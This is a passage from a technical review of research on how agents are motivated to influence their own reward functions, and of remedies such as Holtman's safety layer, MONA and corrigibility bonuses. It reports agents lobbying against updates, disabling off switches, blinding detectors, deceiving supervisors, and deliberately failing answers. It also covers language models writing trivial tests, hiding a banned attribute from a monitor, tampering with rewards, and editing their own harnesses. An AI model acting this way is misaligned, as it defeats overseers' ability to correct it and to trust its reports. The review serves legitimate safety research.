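This objection does not apply when the compensation is based on the situation the agent has actually reached. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, V*(R) depends on everything the agent has observed by the time of the change. After tails, the most reward it could have received under R is zero, so pressing the button brings no extra reward and the arm is useless. The estimate of V*(R) must account for what the button press reveals about the coin. If it treated the coin as still undecided after the arm had moved, the agent would receive 5 after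 tails and could gain by building the arm.

### Holtman's safety layer

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) extends these payments to reward functions that people can replace repeatedly. The agent has a permanent container reward function, which refers to a second function called the payload. Authorized people can upload a new payload through an input terminal. If i is the present payload and p the payload one step earlier, the agent's reward in each step is

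reward under i + V*(p) − V*(i)

The last two terms cancel unless the payload has just changed. Both terms are values from the agent's present state, so the compensation does not reward the agent for arranging an update after bad luck.

Holtman proves that the agent always chooses the action that would be best if its present payload never changed, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls future signals from the terminal. The first property requires the terminal to record the previous payload correctly. The second also requires that the signals inside the agent's processor affect the outside world only through the agent's actions, an assumption similar to the privacy assumption that Everitt and colleagues make for current-weight evaluation.

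In the car factory simulation, an agent without the payments lobbied to delay the update, while the agent with the safety layer never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. Both agents could predict their world perfectly, so the simulation tested the formula only with exact values, not with estimation errors.

In a second simulation, some lobbying returned. Here, if the factory keeps building petrol cars after the update, people conclude that it is faulty and disable the machinery for making them. The agent would in fact switch to electric cars, but it plans as if its old payload would last. It therefore plans for a future in which people disable the machinery, and it lobbies to delay this. Only agents with intermediate lobbying power did so. Holtman finds it encouraging that the most powerful agents did not lobby, but a single small simulation is weak evidence for a general trend.

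The agent also prepares poorly for updates, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. In one run, just before the update, it stopped production to build extra petrol-car machinery that it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on its electric-car machinery and had nothing useful to do once that machinery broke. Holtman fixed the second problem with a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent can no longer earn enough from electric cars. For the delivery robot, a similar penalty could apply whenever its brakes were too worn for safe work at the strict weight. The designer has to anticipate which abilities a later reward function will need, although Holtman suggests using a large and varied set of possible functions.

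The agent's indifference covers only the signals from the terminal, so the agent might still dismantle the terminal itself for spare parts. It might also build other agents that have no terminal. The 2019 paper reports that a related design meets all the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a safe shutdown button, including one on the agents it builds. The 2020 paper nevertheless describes controlling such agents as a largely open problem.

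### A bonus for accepting the change

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) rewards each action in advance instead of compensating the agent after its reward function changes. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. For each action, it predicts the return it would get under its present reward function if it refused updates. It receives the predicted return immediately, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

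If the delivery robot refuses the strict weight, leaving the detector alone would be worth 85 and blinding it would be worth 65. Accepting the strict weight adds δ to either figure, so the robot's best option is to leave the detector alone and accept, which is worth 85 + δ. The calculation never uses the robot's value at the strict weight, so errors in that value have no effect. Errors in the other predictions matter only if they change which action ranks highest, for instance if the robot overestimates the value of blinding the detector by more than 20.

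Hudson tested the method in small gridworlds. Agents trained the standard way resisted updates, while those trained with the transformed reward accepted them. Language models given the idea in a prompt were also much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

Like compensation, the method does not discourage an action that prevents updates without losing the agent any value, so Hudson recommends making any interference with the update system lose it at least a little. The method also ranks actions by the value they would have if the robot kept its lenient weight, so the robot has no reason to service its brakes.

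## How the training method decides whether the incentive is acted on

The remedies so far change the agent's objective. The training method also matters, because two agents with the same reward can learn different behaviour if their training assigns credit differently.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if some behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. Otherwise it is revealed, though a learner may still not act on it, for instance because it has too little data. The calculations and diagrams in earlier sections show at most that an incentive is present.

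In small environments, agents trained with ordinary methods often act on the incentive. Armstrong and colleagues' Q-learning agent took the money without asking its parents. In Opryshko and colleagues' version of the rocks and diamonds environment, an agent trained with an ordinary algorithm learned to use the switch that made rocks give reward.

### How far ahead the agent plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether short planning horizons make influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by describing three effects of a longer horizon, any of which may apply to a particular kind of influence.

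A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes twenty steps, an agent that optimizes over ten cannot do it during training. A longer horizon also gives later rewards more time to make up for an initial loss. Showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 in the first step and 100 in each later one, so the total is 0 over two steps and 100 over three.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include losses that a shorter one leaves out. For example, a recommender that plans far enough ahead avoids clickbait because it counts the engagement it will lose when users stop trusting it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

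A longer horizon has this benefit only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Lost engagement does lower it, but weight steering tends to keep the harm it causes out of the reward. Once the delivery robot has blinded its detector, endangering people reduces its reward by 0.5 per step instead of 4, however far ahead it looks. A longer horizon would deter the robot only if it later lost reward in some other way, for example because a technician took it out of service after a collision. With weight steering, a longer horizon is therefore usually riskier.

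Training with a short horizon can still leave an agent with an incentive for influence, because some influence is rewarded within a single step. It also makes the agent less capable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon cannot reliably remove every such incentive.

### An overseer's approval in place of planning

*MONA* proposes a way to keep a short horizon without losing all the benefits of planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximize

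immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn plans with many steps, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. The overseer has to judge an action without observing its results.

In the paper's theorem, the agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. Its objective for each action excludes later rewards, so no path through a later state leads to anything it is trying to maximize.

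The agent still has a reason to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human overseer expect good results from a bad action.

The paper tests the method in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, which closely resembles the case of the blinded detector. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and nearly double its return.

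*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original experiment's released data, which cover neural networks trained with PPO. Heath also tried replacing the ideal approval score with one that classifiers learned from examples.

| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
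| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The middle row shows what the method can do with nearly perfect oversight, since the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. The last row is much weaker evidence, because that run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath also acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to block a camera.

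In a version of the experiment that computed the best policy exactly, *MONA* varied the horizon from one step to the full fifty. With a horizon of one and accurate approval, the agent never learned to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any blocking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe.

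When MONA training started from a network that always blocked the camera, the network stopped doing so. MONA can therefore remove the behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

Approval loses its protective effect if it depends on observed outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot's overseer lets the robot run for ten steps after each action and uses the recorded return as approval. Blinding the detector would then score 65, compared with 8 for leaving it alone, so the overseer would have recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. *MONA* recommends that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next.

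The protection also depends on what counts as one step. The delivery robot loses 20 by blinding its detector and gains 7.7 per step, so blinding it is a net loss within a single step. If the designer grouped three steps into one, the robot would gain 23.1 and blind the detector even with a horizon of one. *MONA* therefore advises keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate reliably. The method also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, so the paper advised against using it on the systems of 2025.

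### What the learning rule leaves out

A learning rule can also hide an incentive from an agent with a long horizon. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose chosen action may not be the one that takes place, for example because a supervisor steps in. They compare four algorithms. Three of them learn a table of values Q(s, a), the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. They move each entry towards

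reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)

but they make different assumptions about the next action. Q-learning assumes the best action in the table, and virtual Sarsa takes one from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually takes place, including any change by the supervisor. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, has no table. It tries out whole policies and moves towards those with the highest return.

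In the test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

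The returns below follow from these numbers, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Learned behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Choose reality and try to exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and tries to exploit the flaw everywhere | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, behaves properly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |
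| None (honest behaviour, for comparison) | Chooses reality and does the task properly everywhere | 1.8 |

Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its runs. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Both rules calculate the next state's value from the action the agent would choose there, even if the supervisor would stop it. Empirical Sarsa's value estimates account for the supervisor's later interventions, so the agent learns to avoid the real task. The evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest return, which is to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest return may be preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

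Ignoring interventions has disadvantages too. In two other gridworlds, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank whisky that made many of their later actions random. The other two algorithms disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if the designer treated the whisky's effect as part of the environment's response to the chosen action.

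Q-learning ignores changes that occur between the choice of an action and its execution, but it accounts for a change of weights, which reaches the agent through the next state and its rewards. That is why Armstrong and colleagues' agent learned to avoid evidence about its reward. To make the agent ignore its influence on its weights, the designer has to change the learning rule. Suppose an action changes the weights from θ to θ′, and the agent keeps a separate table of values for each setting of the weights. Ordinary Q-learning looks up the next state in the table for θ′. If it used the table for θ instead, the agent would value the future as if the weights had not changed, like an agent that uses TI-ignoring current-weight evaluation.

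### When selection brings the incentive back

Krueger and colleagues show that an outer layer of training can reveal an incentive that the inner layer hides. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. It gains 1 if it cooperated in the previous step, loses 0.5 if it cooperates now, and loses another 0.5 whatever it does. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, but defecting earns 0.5 more in any single step. Krueger and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0, so only the current reward counted and the agents should have learned to defect.

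With ordinary training, agents almost always defected. With population-based training, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals between selections were short. The reward function and discount factor stayed the same, but agents that had been cooperating got more reward at the moment of selection than agents that had been defecting, so cooperators spread through the population.

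Q-learning sometimes cooperated even without a population. With γ = 0 and a tenth of its actions chosen at random, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent tends to repeat its previous action, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. The algorithm treats this correlation as an effect of the current action. Setting γ to zero is therefore not enough to make an agent short-sighted.

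Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. A test on weak learners can therefore miss an incentive that stronger learners would act on.

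The same could happen to the delivery robot. With a horizon of one step, it leaves its detector alone because blinding it would lose 20 to gain 7.7. But suppose a developer trains a population of these robots and, as in these experiments, selects them by their reward in the last step of each interval. A robot that happened to blind its detector earlier earns 8.5 in that step, compared with 0.8 for a robot working slowly with an intact detector. The 20 it lost earlier does not affect selection, so robots that tend to blind their detectors become more common.

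Krueger and colleagues propose moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that other learners receive the later benefits of its actions. In the cooperation test and a similar prediction test, this swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to close to the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. The method did not work well in the recommender simulation.

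### Weights adjusted by the training loop

Sometimes the training procedure sets the weights instead of a rule that reads the state. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on the average safety cost. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is called a multiplier. After each batch of experience, the procedure changes it to

new λ = λ + η(average cost − limit)

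but never lets it fall below zero. The number η controls how fast λ changes. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose fast work among people has a cost of 5 per step and slow work has none, the limit is 1 and η is 0.1. The delivery robot earns 10 − 5λ by working fast and 4 by working slowly, so it works fast when λ is below 1.2. Each batch of fast work raises λ by 0.4 and each batch of slow work lowers it by 0.1. If the robot adapts fully after each update, it ends up working fast in about one batch out of five, which keeps the average cost at the limit.

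Training fixes λ before each batch begins, so a small change in the policy changes the reward T − λC only through T and C. If λ also responded to the policy within the batch, the change in reward would include another term, −C times the change in λ, which is the steering term in another form. The robot's actions affect the next value of λ, but training does not credit them with the next batch's rewards, so the robot has no direct reason to move λ.

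This changes if the agent plans across the update. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the robot works for two batches of ten steps each.

| Plan | Reward in first batch | λ in second batch | Reward in second batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then slow | 50 | 1.4 | 40 | 90 |
| Slow, then fast | 40 | 0.9 | 55 | 95 |

A robot that treats λ as constant works fast first, because fast work earns 5 per step and slow work earns 4. A robot that includes the update to λ in its plan works slowly first, which lowers λ, and then works fast at the lower penalty. Both robots endanger people for ten steps, though an observer might mistake the second robot's slow start for caution.

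If the procedure changes λ during an episode and the agent optimizes the whole episode's return, the update becomes part of the agent's planning problem. Population-based training could have a similar effect, because selecting robots by their reward in the second batch would favour those that had worked slowly just before it.

Even if the multiplier is constant and the agent has no reason to influence it, the designer has to protect the sensor that records the cost. If the robot can cover that sensor, fast work immediately earns 10 per step instead of 5 at λ = 1.

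Some methods for training language models give the penalty on long answers more weight when the model usually answers the prompt correctly, so that it is brief on easy problems and can take longer on hard ones. A model might therefore seem to gain by getting some answers wrong on purpose.

In a simple version, the model writes n answers to a prompt and gets k of them right. Each correct answer earns 1, and every answer loses k/n times its scaled length, which averages L. The group's total reward is k − kL, or k(1 − L). If L is below 1, each additional correct answer raises the total, so even a model that planned over the whole group would not benefit from failing on purpose. If L is above 1, deliberate failure raises the total. The designer can remove this incentive by keeping L, the average penalty when every answer is correct, below the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

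### Evidence from language models

In one experiment in *MONA*, a language model helped set the standard for its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered.

When ordinary reinforcement learning optimized both steps together, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its recorded reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. MONA, which used the same rewards but optimized each step separately, produced a lower recorded reward and much better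 programs. The results were similar across ten runs of each method. The setting was artificial, because the researchers had told the model to program badly so that it had room to improve.

In a second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor for references to nationality found almost none. MONA prevented this as long as the approval did not depend on outcomes. When the researchers based the approval on a frozen model's decision from each summary, the hidden signals returned.

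In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a contrived series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward. The model then tampered with the reward itself in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%. This showed that reward tampering could generalize from simpler kinds of gaming, but the model was much weaker than those of 2026, so the rate is a poor guide to current systems.

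*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated reward hacking, which includes reward tampering, as "weakly plausible" on the basis of two studies. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. Both studies found reward hacking only at low rates and in artificial settings, and none of the 19 gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use.

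Other evidence comes from agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the code around a language model that runs it, scores the results and decides which version to keep. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used an AI auditor to examine published runs of four such systems and of a fifth that automates research. The auditor looked for edits that compromised the process, such as by replacing a measured accuracy with a perfect score. The share of iterations with at least one flagged edit ranged from 18.3% to 84.6% across the systems. In the two systems with the longest runs, the best final agents contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 flagged edits, some from the first ten iterations.

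These figures measure only indirectly how often agents act on an incentive. The definition of tampering doesn't depend on the model's intent or on whether the edit raised its score. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found about 75% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag nearly half of iterations that contained ten harmless edits of the same kind. It is still worrying that flagged edits persist, because selection can preserve a faulty scoring procedure long after the edit that introduced it.

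None of these language-model experiments used objective weights that varied with a state the model could influence. A direct test could train two copies of a chatbot on the total reward from whole conversations. A gate would recalculate the first copy's weights at every turn from the conversation so far, but set the second copy's weights only once, from the user's first message. If only the first copy learned to steer users towards subjects where safety has little weight, that would be good evidence that the changing weights were the cause.
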